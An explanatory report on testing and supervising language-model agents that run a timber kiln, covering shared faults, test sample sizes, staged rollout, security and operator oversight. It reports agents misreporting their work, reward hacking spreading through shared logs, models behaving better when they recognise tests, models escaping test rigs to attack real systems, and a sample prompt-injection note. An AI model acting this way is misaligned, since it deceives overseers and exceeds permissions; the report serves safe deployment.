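RISE is working on adding descriptions to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it is and which values are plausible. A reading of 50 degrees is ordinary in a timber kiln but may mean a serious fault in a cooling system. Such descriptions should help an agent reject an absurd reading, but I expect them to help less with slow drift.

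 A moisture reading of 14% is plausible even when the true figure is 9%.

Agents did better in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, where they diagnosed faults in a simulated six-module factory without any instructions for handling failures. The nine test tasks included a silent hardware fault. One possible reason is that a machine that silently skips a step leaves the factory in a state that contradicts the plan, while a drifting sensor corrupts the description of the state itself, so the agent may have nothing to compare it with.

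### How the two agents come to share mistakes

The easiest way to build a supervisor agent is to call the worker agent's model again with a different prompt, as Vyas and Mercangöz did in their reactor simulations. But if the model has wrongly learned from its training data that oak tolerates the same heat as pine, it can make an error as the worker and then approve it as the supervisor.

Using a different model for the supervisor than for the worker helps only as far as the two make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same program, then ran the versions through a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs were hard for everyone. Language models may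 also share blind spots. In Li's coding study, all three judges, which came from two developers, accepted a larger share of failures from more capable agents. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that four models' failures barely overlapped in a simulated control room under deliberate attack, and that the same model-based safety advisor could help one model's team and hurt another's. An owner can't count on so little overlap when every model relies on the same faulty thermometer.

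Documents and instructions are another shared input. If someone has filed the pine schedule under oak, both agents will look up the same wrong temperatures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the first error. In ten of them, a managing agent had given its team a garbled or substituted task, so the working agents never received the original one. A verifier given the same wrong task can only check the team's answer against that task.

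The worker agent's own reports can also mislead the supervisor. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor agent that read only those reports would have seen an ordinary wait, but it could have found the mistake by checking the user list and the message log.

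In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 19 they acknowledged it and carried on, as when a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. In 41 they never mentioned it. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error, typically because the agents changed their next step and kept the false belief behind it.

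Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. In the other 27 runs, the record held nothing that contradicted the error, so even a careful reviewer would have needed new information, such as a reading from another sensor. They based the 74% estimate on transcripts that Claude annotated, and didn't rerun the tasks with such a reviewer. The tasks were question answering and programming. They also studied only failures. Successful runs may contain many contradictions too, and a supervisor agent that reacted to all of them would raise many false alarms.

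### When the agents influence each other

Agents can also fail together because each relies on somebody else to check. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

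With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases that the teams' software caught was about 59 percentage points lower than for a single agent. With the two least capable models, the gap was about 5 points or less. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one model working alone is therefore weak evidence about how a team will do, and so is a team's good result on a different task.

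The teams tested the finished sepsis software less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This is a problem for plans to add a supervisor agent, whose whole job is review. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, a named agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it.

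All the teams ran on Claude models and none controlled a plant, but the kiln's owner can check for the same problem by running the worker agent on recorded situations, once with the supervisor agent mentioned in the prompt and once without that mention, and comparing how often it proposes something unsafe. The owner can also make the supervisor agent responsible in writing for the condition of the load and let it request a heat cut unprompted. This gives the supervisor agent far less power than the safety lead had in the study, so it may work less well, but it keeps the limits on what the model can control.

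A bad approval can also lead to more bad proposals. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Once a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

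Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was approved than after. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% did when the record showed it as accepted. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

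Suppose six kilns share a log of approved proposals, and the supervisor agent once approves running a kiln at 59% heat all night with the vents shut, just under the 60% limit. The worker agents at the other five kilns may treat that approval as permission to do the same. The accident calculation treats each miss as independent, so it would underestimate the risk.

The owner can keep old proposals out of the worker agents' prompts and start a fresh agent for each load. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. If a bad approval is already in the log, it is safer to remove it from everything the agents read and keep it in the owner's own records than to add a note withdrawing it. A line saying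 that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

### Separating the layers and testing the result

The most valuable change at the kiln is to give the trip its own thermometer. The table shows the total accident rate for four arrangements, all of which use the original supervisor agent and trip.

| Arrangement | Accidents per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
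| Both agents and the trip read one thermometer | 0.186 | 5.4 years |
| The trip has its own thermometer, but 5% of drifts affect both | 0.0143 | 70 years |
| The trip has its own thermometer, and no drift affects both | 0.0053 | 189 years |
| As above, and software that compares the two catches nine in ten drifts | 0.00365 | 274 years |

An owner might get the result in the second row by buying two thermometers of the same model, mounting them side by side in the hot, damp air and having one technician calibrate both against the same faulty reference. A different type of thermometer in another part of the kiln, calibrated on another day with another instrument, should share fewer faults. Ordinary software should make the comparison in the last row and respond to a disagreement by turning the heat down and alerting the operator. Even then, the kiln is only back to one accident in 274 years,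 so the owner still needs a better trip or one of the other improvements to reach the target.

The owner can check the moisture sensor by measuring the outgoing air, because water that leaves the boards has to leave through the vents. If the sensor shows the boards drying quickly while that air carries almost no extra water, one of the readings is wrong. Weighing a few sample boards by hand is slower but doesn't depend on the sensor.

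The supervisor agent should also get its readings directly from the control system, never from the worker agent's summary. Wang and colleagues found that a provenance rule, which bars agents from storing any claim without a source, would have been the most direct control in 20 of the 95 failures they studied, more than any other control. At the kiln, software could refuse any proposal that cites a reading without naming the sensor and the time. This would stop invented readings, but wrong readings from a drifting thermometer would still pass because they do have a source.

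Before paying for a second supervisor agent that runs on a different model, the owner should measure how far the two models' errors overlap:

overlap = unsafe proposals that both miss ÷ unsafe proposals that the first one misses

Suppose each model misses 20 of 200 unsafe test proposals. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 2 of the same proposals, an overlap of 10%. If both miss the same 10, the overlap is 50%, and adding the second model halves the misses instead of cutting them tenfold. With the thermometer problem solved and both approvals required, the kiln would then have 3.65 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0018 accidents a year, or about one every 550 years. An owner who assumed independence would expect about one every 2,700 years and wrongly conclude that the kiln met its target. The second model also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly stops 1% of safe proposals, the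 operator could get up to 730 false alarms a year instead of 365.

A low overlap on proposals with correct readings doesn't show how the layers respond when an input they share is wrong, so the owner also has to test all the layers together with a fault in something they share. In a simulated kiln, the thermometer might drift by 1 °C a week while both agents, the fixed checks and the trip run as they would in the plant. The engineers record which layer reacts first and how hot the air is by then. They should repeat the test with a drifting moisture sensor, a wrong page in the manual and a vent that reports the wrong position. They also need to test the drift at several speeds, because an agent that receives only the last six hours of readings has almost no chance of noticing 1 °C a week.

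## How much testing is enough and when it must be repeated

A supervisor agent that catches ten unsafe proposals out of ten may still miss one in five in the long run, because an agent with that miss rate would catch all ten about one time in nine. The plant owner needs enough test cases to rule out such luck. The cases also have to resemble what happens in the plant, and the result applies only to the version of the agent tested.

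### The number of cases behind a claim

If a supervisor agent misses a share p of unsafe proposals, it catches each one with probability 1 − p, and it catches n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually want 95% confidence. They choose n so that an agent with a miss rate of p would get through the test without a miss only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

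To support a claim that the miss rate is below a small value p, a test needs about 3 ÷ p faulty proposals, all of them caught. Schall wrote 43 faulty proposals and the fixed checks caught them all, which supports only a claim that the miss rate is below 6.7%.

In the kiln example, where all numbers are illustrative, there are 3.65 unsafe proposals a year. Meeting the accident target by lowering the miss rate alone would require a miss rate of 10% ÷ 3.65, or 2.74% (rounded to 2.7% in the earlier calculations).

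| Miss rate below | Unsafe cases without a miss | Years for the kiln to produce them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 8 |
| 2.74% | 108 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 82 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 821 |

The owner can't wait 30 years, so nearly all of these cases have to come from a simulator.

To pass the test reliably, an agent needs a miss rate well below the one claimed. An agent that misses 1% of unsafe proposals has only a 34% chance of getting through 108 cases without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it would have to miss no more than about one in 1,000. The owner can allow one miss, but the test then needs 172 cases to support the same claim. The owner has to choose the rule before the test starts, because adding cases after a miss until the result looks acceptable invalidates the 95% confidence level.

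Trying many versions of a prompt has the same effect. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts, each with a true miss rate of 2.74%. If their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the 108 cases by luck. The team should tune its prompts on one set of cases and run the final test on a second, unseen set.

A single total can also hide a weakness against one kind of danger. If the 108 cases contain 27 each of excess heat, closed vents, late changes and contradictory readings, a perfect score supports only a claim that the miss rate for each danger is below 10.5%. With 29 of each, or 116 in all, the owner can claim a miss rate below 10%. The accident calculation cannot assume a miss rate lower than 10% for an ordinary supervisor agent.

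### Very low failure rates

Testing cannot directly show that the kiln meets its accident target. To show with 95% confidence that the kiln averages at most one fire per 1,000 years, the owner would need about 3,000 years of operation without a fire, or 500 years with six identical kilns.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected time to see a single failure is about 1.14 million years if one copy is tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies are tested at once. The paper is about conventional software, but the arithmetic is the same for a language model.

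Butler and Finelli also found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day. The kiln's agents make about four decisions an hour, so they can also be tested faster than real time. If a review takes 20 seconds, a computer can run 3,000 unsafe cases in about 17 hours. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and here an engineer who spends ten minutes labelling each case needs 500 hours.

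According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if all we know about a system is that it has run for some period without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. Six months without failure at the kiln would therefore give an even chance of six more, but would not justify expecting 1,000 years.

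Stronger claims require other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual kinds, including the developer's record. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, the expected chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so the figure is only 91% for a supplier whose nine installations all succeeded. Even that assumes the new plant is similar to the old ones. Published research is not much help either, since Dantas and colleagues judged only 6 of the 38 agent safety studies they reviewed to have a low risk of bias.

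The remaining option is to test each layer separately and multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the layers share no faults. Testing is feasible for both the trip's PFD of 0.01 and the supervisor agent's 10%.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say they never meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, making very large simulated tests affordable, and they expect other doubts to matter more, such as whether the test software works and whether its expected answers are correct. At the kiln, a supervisor agent with a miss rate of 0.1% would miss about 3 of 3,000 unsafe cases. If the simulator labels 1% of those cases wrongly, the owner can't tell the 3 misses from the 30 labelling errors without rechecking the labels.

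### Why the cases may count for less

Running one scenario 100 times should not count as testing 100 cases, even though language models give different answers to the same input. If a model is wrong about how much heat oak tolerates, it will probably be wrong in most of the runs, and likewise if it is right. The repeats show how consistent the agent is in that one situation, but not how it behaves in others.

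Slightly altered copies of a scenario have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent cases that such a set is worth:

effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose engineers write 12 scenarios and make nine versions of each, giving 108 cases, and the supervisor misses none. If ρ is 0.5, the 108 cases are worth about 22 independent ones and support a miss rate below 13%. But engineers can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count only the 12 scenarios, which supports a miss rate below 22%.

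Ignoring that test tasks come in related groups can produce false findings. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly declared one system better than another in 19% of trials. Comparing by project reduced this to 3.5%.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that test cases must statistically represent real use. For the kiln, a result from pine in summer may not hold for frozen oak in January. Mohammadi's customer-service runs suggested that planted faults can also be easier to spot than natural ones. The engineers should take as many cases as they can from maintenance records, near misses and other kilns, and fill the gaps with invented ones.

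A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and then generally behaved unusually well. In about 13% of cases, it said it was being tested or refused to answer. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, bad behaviour increased in some tests. The model still did at least as well as its predecessors, so recognition explained only part of its improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

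None of these tests involved a plant, and nobody has shown that a supervisor agent reviews kiln settings more carefully when a case looks like a test. If it does, testing will understate its miss rate. Engineers can easily remove some clues, such as overly round readings or a file called "fault case 17". The share of unsafe proposals is also a clue, since half of the cases in a typical test are unsafe and almost no proposals in a working plant are. To make unsafe cases rarer in the test, the engineers could hide 108 of them among 10,800 proposals, which would take 60 hours of computing at 20 seconds a review.

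The owner can also check directly whether the agent behaves differently in the test rig than on live data. The engineers take a few hundred borderline proposals that the agent has already reviewed on live data and run them through the rig. If the agent stops clearly more of them there, the owner shouldn't rely on the miss rate from the rig.

### From recordings to limited authority

Each kind of test leaves something out, so the owner should use several and give the agents more power only after each one. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in computer systems that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote it with agencies from six other countries. It recommends testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems outside production, and on the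 live plant only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere. The guidance doesn't define "sufficient", so the criteria below for the kiln are illustrative.

| Stage | Start when | Move on when | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The owner has fixed the versions of both agents and has a year of readings | The supervisor agent wrongly stops at most 1% of proposals | How the kiln would have responded to the agents' settings |
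| Simulator with injected faults | The simulator reproduces past loads, including some that went wrong | The supervisor agent stops 116 new unsafe proposals and allows 299 needed heat cuts, with no errors | Dangers that nobody thought to simulate |
| Hardware in the loop | The versions that passed in the simulator run on the real controllers | Every rehearsed outage, late verdict and jammed vent ends in the right setting | How often the agent's judgement is wrong |
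| Shadow operation | Engineers have confirmed that the agents cannot send commands to the kiln | Three months pass with the expected false alarms and no unexplained gaps | The miss rate, or the effects of the agents' own settings |
| Advice only | Operators can run the kiln without the agents | Engineers find no unsafe advice in three more months | What happens when nobody checks the advice |
| Limited authority | The fixed limits, backup controller and trip all work with the agents switched off | The owner widens one limit at a time, after new tests | How the agents behave outside their limits |

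Measuring the false-alarm rate takes the least work with recorded data. The worker agent makes proposals from last year's readings, and the supervisor agent reviews them. It stops about 368 of the 36,500 proposals. Engineers need to label only those, because almost all the rest are safe. But the recordings can't show what would have happened if the kiln had followed the proposals. If the worker agent proposes less heat than the kiln actually received, the next recorded temperature still reflects the old setting.

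A simulator removes that limitation because its temperature responds to the agents. It also shows what the worker agent does after a refusal. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on simulated missions such as medical evacuations. A planner that didn't know the rules broke them in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. After four in five refusals, the planner still found a way to finish within the rules. The kiln's owner needs to know how often the worker agent finds an allowed setting after a refusal, because the kiln gets no new setting while the agent keeps proposing the same forbidden one.

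In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer replaces the kiln, sending simulated temperatures to the real controllers, gateway and trip and reading their commands. Engineers should use this test to unplug the network, delay a verdict by ten minutes and check that a blocked proposal leaves the setting unchanged. They can run many of these tests faster on virtual controllers, which CISA recommends where physical effects don't matter, but they still have to test the trip on its real hardware.

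In shadow operation, the agents receive live readings and the software records their decisions without carrying them out. Three months produce about 9,100 proposals and 91 false alarms, give or take 19, which is enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. But the expected number of unsafe proposals in that time is only 0.9, and there is a 40% chance of seeing none. A perfect record over three months is therefore almost no evidence of how often the supervisor misses unsafe proposals. Shadow operation is still worth the wait, because live data contain late readings, mislabelled loads and night-time outages that were not included in the simulator.

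During the advice stage, people begin to act on the agents' verdicts, so poor advice can do harm. Engineers should review the recommendations that operators rejected as well as those they followed. A rejection may mean that an agent has misunderstood something about the kiln, or that the operators have stopped reading the advice.

Limited authority might mean one kiln, on the day shift, with heat changes of at most 2 °C. CISA advises against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, except to a limited extent, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. The guidance also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agents' authority should therefore never include the trip, however well the earlier stages went. The agencies expect language models to be used mostly in business systems, away from the equipment, so giving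 agents even limited authority over a kiln goes beyond the typical use they describe.

### Testing against attackers

The sample sizes above assume that dangerous cases arise by chance, but an attacker looks for them. Even if the supervisor agent catches 299 random unsafe proposals, an attacker needs to find only one that it would miss, and can then use it repeatedly. Security testers therefore search for weaknesses instead of estimating a miss rate.

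The usual framework for industrial plants is IEC 62443, a series of standards on control system security. It divides a plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between zones). The owner sets a target security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 against skilled attackers with large resources. Unlike a SIL, a security level has no failure probability attached.

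The kiln's two agents could share one zone, with the heat and vent controllers in a second and the trip in a third. The gateway would be the only conduit from the agents to the controllers, and no conduit would lead from the agents to the trip. Testers then try to break this arrangement from the agents' computer by changing the trip's limit, writing to channels that aren't on the gateway's list and sending settings faster than the gateway allows.

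The agents also need tests for prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as information contains instructions. A delivery note might say that the vents are under repair and that the shift manager has already approved all heat increases. Testers plant such messages in every source the supervisor agent reads and count how many verdicts change. They should include multi-step attacks. Kekatos and colleagues cite success rates above 90% against leading models for attacks that chain tool calls, which checks on single calls can't detect. In their own simulations, monitors for location, timing and text stopped every attack when all three were used together, but any one or two of them let many through. This protection depended on the monitors covering every tool the agent could use and on evidence that an attacker couldn't forge. A kiln monitor would be vulnerable to a falsified temperature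 reading for the same reason.

CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no permanent access to the plant. Such designs work for recorded data, shadow operation and advice. An agent that changes settings needs a path back to the controllers, so the last stage creates the largest new opening for an attacker. The owner has to repeat the security tests at that stage, even if the agent recently passed them all.

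### Isolating the test rig

A test rig can do damage if it is connected to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports a similar incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a secure test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

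Unlike those models, a kiln agent isn't asked to attack computer systems. But a fault-injection test deliberately produces dangerous proposals, and one wrong network address could send them to a working kiln. The rig needs its own network and passwords that don't work in the plant, because telling the agents that the kiln is simulated doesn't prevent this mistake. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the engineers should wire the heating output to a lamp or a meter, so that a mistaken command cannot heat a kiln.

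Before each series of tests, testers should try to reach the plant and the internet from the rig and confirm that both attempts fail. Shadow operation needs extra care because it requires live readings from the plant. A one-way data link lets these readings out and physically prevents commands from travelling back.

### What forces a retest

Test results apply only to the particular combination of models, prompts, tools, sensors and process that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a correction can invalidate them, because a bad fix can add a new fault with no upper limit on the harm it does. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the changed software for a long time without a failure.

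A model's behaviour can change a lot between versions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A 0% result should be reported with the number of trials, since zero in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later clarified that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

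Newer versions can also get worse at some things. Thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. A worker agent that did this might not mention a stuck vent, and the supervisor agent would then review a proposal without being told about the fault that makes it dangerous.

| Change | What the kiln's owner repeats |
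|---|---|
| New model for either agent | Every stage up to shadow operation, and the security tests |
| New prompt, manual or operating rule | Recorded data, and the simulator with cases the team hasn't used before |
| New tool or gateway channel | Simulator, hardware in the loop and security tests |
| Sensor replaced, moved or recalibrated | The tests with shared faults, hardware in the loop and one load in shadow operation |
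| New timber, fans or drying schedule | The accident calculation, the simulator and the first few loads in shadow operation |

A supervisor agent needs to be tested in full again when the worker agent gets a new model, even if the supervisor hasn't changed, because the supervisor's error rates depend on which model's work it reviews.

These rules work only if the owner knows about every change. Version pinning (fixing exactly which version runs) should cover the model, its settings, the prompts, the documents it consults and the software around it. CISA advises owners to require suppliers to explain how their products use AI, tell customers when they discover that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch AI features on or off. A model on the owner's own computers changes only when somebody changes it, so it is also useful to ask, as CISA suggests, whether the product can run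 on site without a constant internet connection.

Pinning a rented model's version only postpones the problem, because the provider will eventually withdraw that version. Kekatos and colleagues describe models as bought-in parts that change on the supplier's schedule. If the kiln's retest takes five months, including three in shadow operation, and the contract gives one month's notice, the old version will be withdrawn four months before the retest ends. The owner can run the replacement in shadow operation while the old version is still working, or return to the fixed drying schedule until the tests are complete. The same choice arises when an urgent security patch can't wait for a full retest.

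The engineers can speed up part of the work by running last month's 3,000 proposals through the old and new versions and examining only the verdicts that differ. If none differ, the two versions probably give different verdicts on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary proposals. This does not replace the simulator, because the month probably contained no dangerous proposals, and the versions may still differ on those.

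### Watching the agents in service

Once the agents have some authority, engineers keep auditing random samples of their decisions and check the risky ones more often. If engineers recalculate the error rate every week and act as soon as the result looks clear, they can't rely on ordinary 95% intervals, which don't account for repeated checks. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues checked such intervals after every task up to the 3,000th. The intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for continual checking. The confidence sequence's guarantee applies only to one unchanged agent with independent tasks, so the count has to start again after each update.

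CISA also tells owners to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. It helps to work out in advance how often each threshold would stop the agents by chance:

- **Six or more blocks in a day.** The kiln normally has about one. Chance alone would produce six about once in four or five years, but if the false-alarm rate rose to 5%, it would happen within about three days on average.
- **A week without a block.** This should happen by chance in fewer than one week in 1,000. The likelier explanation is that the supervisor agent has become disconnected or has started approving everything.
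- **Two misses in 30 planted cases.** The owner slips one known unsafe proposal a day into the supervisor agent's work. An agent that misses 1% of them would reach this threshold in 3.6% of months, and one that has deteriorated to 10% would reach it in 82%.

The planted cases are needed because a serious decline in the supervisor agent would be hard to notice from the number of proposals it blocks. If it went from missing 10% of unsafe proposals to missing half, it would block only about 1.5 fewer proposals a year, out of some 368. Planting dangerous proposals in a working system is risky, so the gateway must recognise each one by a mark that the supervisor agent can't see and refuse it even if the agent approves it. The engineers should first prove in a hardware-in-the-loop test that the gateway does this.

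Some events should suspend the agents' authority without any calculation, such as an approved change that leads to a trip, or an approval that engineers later judge dangerous even if nothing happened. The kiln returns to its fixed drying schedule while engineers investigate.

Investigators can do their job properly only if the log contains everything the supervisor agent received, including the readings, the worker agent's reason and any documents, along with the supervisor's verdict and the versions in use. CISA wants AI systems to have their own identity in the logs, so that nobody confuses an agent's action with an operator's. It also wants the plant's incident plan to cover AI system failures and explain how to bypass the system.

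The engineers can then rerun the decision. If the supervisor agent approves the same bad proposal in 19 of 20 runs, it has probably misunderstood the situation. If it approves in only 1 of 20, the original verdict may have been a chance error that a second run could have caught. Either way, they should turn the incident into new test cases with different timbers, temperatures and wording, as OpenAI turned the Hugging Face incident into a test. Some of those cases should go into the set that is never used for tuning. Otherwise the next version may handle that one incident correctly and still fail when the same fault appears in a different load.

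## What a control-room operator can add

Testing can lower the supervisor agent's miss rate but not bring it to zero, and a person is commonly expected to catch what the agent still misses. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues) describes agents that look for security weaknesses in small nuclear reactors. Human operators stay involved in any decision that affects how the system behaves, but according to the paper, they have limited visibility and attention.

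At the kiln, where all the numbers are illustrative, the supervisor agent approves an unsafe proposal about once in three years. The control-room operator can stop what follows only if five conditions hold:

- **The operator sees the problem.** A bad approval looks like the hundred good ones that day, so something else has to draw attention to it.
- **The operator has independent information.** If the screen shows the same drifting thermometer that misled both agents, it will mislead the operator too.
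- **There is enough time to act.**
- **The operator knows what to do.**
- **The operator has the authority to do it.** Someone who must phone a manager before cutting the heat may lose the minutes that matter.

### The credit for answering an alarm

Layer of protection analysis can credit an operator's response to an alarm, usually with a failure probability of 0.1. HSE calls 0.1 typical for a well-designed system and 0.01 the best that exceptional care can achieve. For a claimed risk reduction of more than tenfold, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety system under IEC 61511. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) found that some companies allowed no credit and others allowed a hundredfold reduction.

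Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response as an independent protection layer (IPL) without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes to notice, diagnose and act; written instructions cover when and how to respond; one person can do it alone; and the equipment shows whether the action worked. If any of these conditions is not met, the owner has to justify the figure by calculation or drills.

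The kiln's alarm cannot give the operator 15 minutes' warning without also sounding on ordinary days. The trip acts at 90 °C, the air can warm by 1 °C a minute, and the coils keep heating for 5 minutes after someone turns them down, so the operator has to act by 85 °C. A 15-minute warning therefore requires an alarm at 70 °C, but the agents may set the air as high as 75 °C. An alarm at 76 °C would avoid this and leave 9 minutes. That might be enough for an operator who is already in the control room and only has to switch off the heat, but the owner would have to show this with drills.

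Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies in which a supervisor handed an operator a card describing an alarm. Every operator took the right action in time, and the average response time for each alarm was between 2 and 7 minutes. If the drills were independent, these results support a failure rate below about 3%. But the card replaced the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether operators would notice a real alarm.

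With the full credit, the operator would be as effective against bad approvals as the backup controller, reducing accidents from one in 274 years to one in about 2,700. According to Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), if the alarm system is poor, the failure rate can easily approach 50%, and the operator's response no longer counts as a protection layer. At a 50% failure rate, the kiln would have one accident in about 550 years.

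Three of Bridges and colleagues' exclusions matter for a supervisor agent. An alarm shown on the ordinary control system gets no credit if the owner already claims credit for that system, so the kiln's alarm needs its own sensor and panel. An operator whose mistake started the event can't be counted on to correct it, so an operator who approves the bad proposal gets no credit for answering the alarm that follows. Diagnosing a novel fault also gets no credit, and an owner expects something close to that from a person who is supposed to spot a plausible but dangerous proposal.

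### What people miss when they review

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising a machine is hard. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Skills fade without use, yet the operator has to take over when the process behaves strangely and requires more skill than usual. Manual operators used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, which someone who has only been monitoring lacks. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the person who has to judge its decisions has "an impossible task".

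To keep operators' skills from fading, she proposed letting them run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or providing a simulator. Running one kiln by hand for a few hours costs its owner little.

Later experiments measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

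*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians benefited on balance from a language model's help. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

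When the model was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The samples are small, and harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, an operator may find it harder to overrule a supervisor agent that cites page 40 of the kiln manual for a wrong approval than one that cites nothing.

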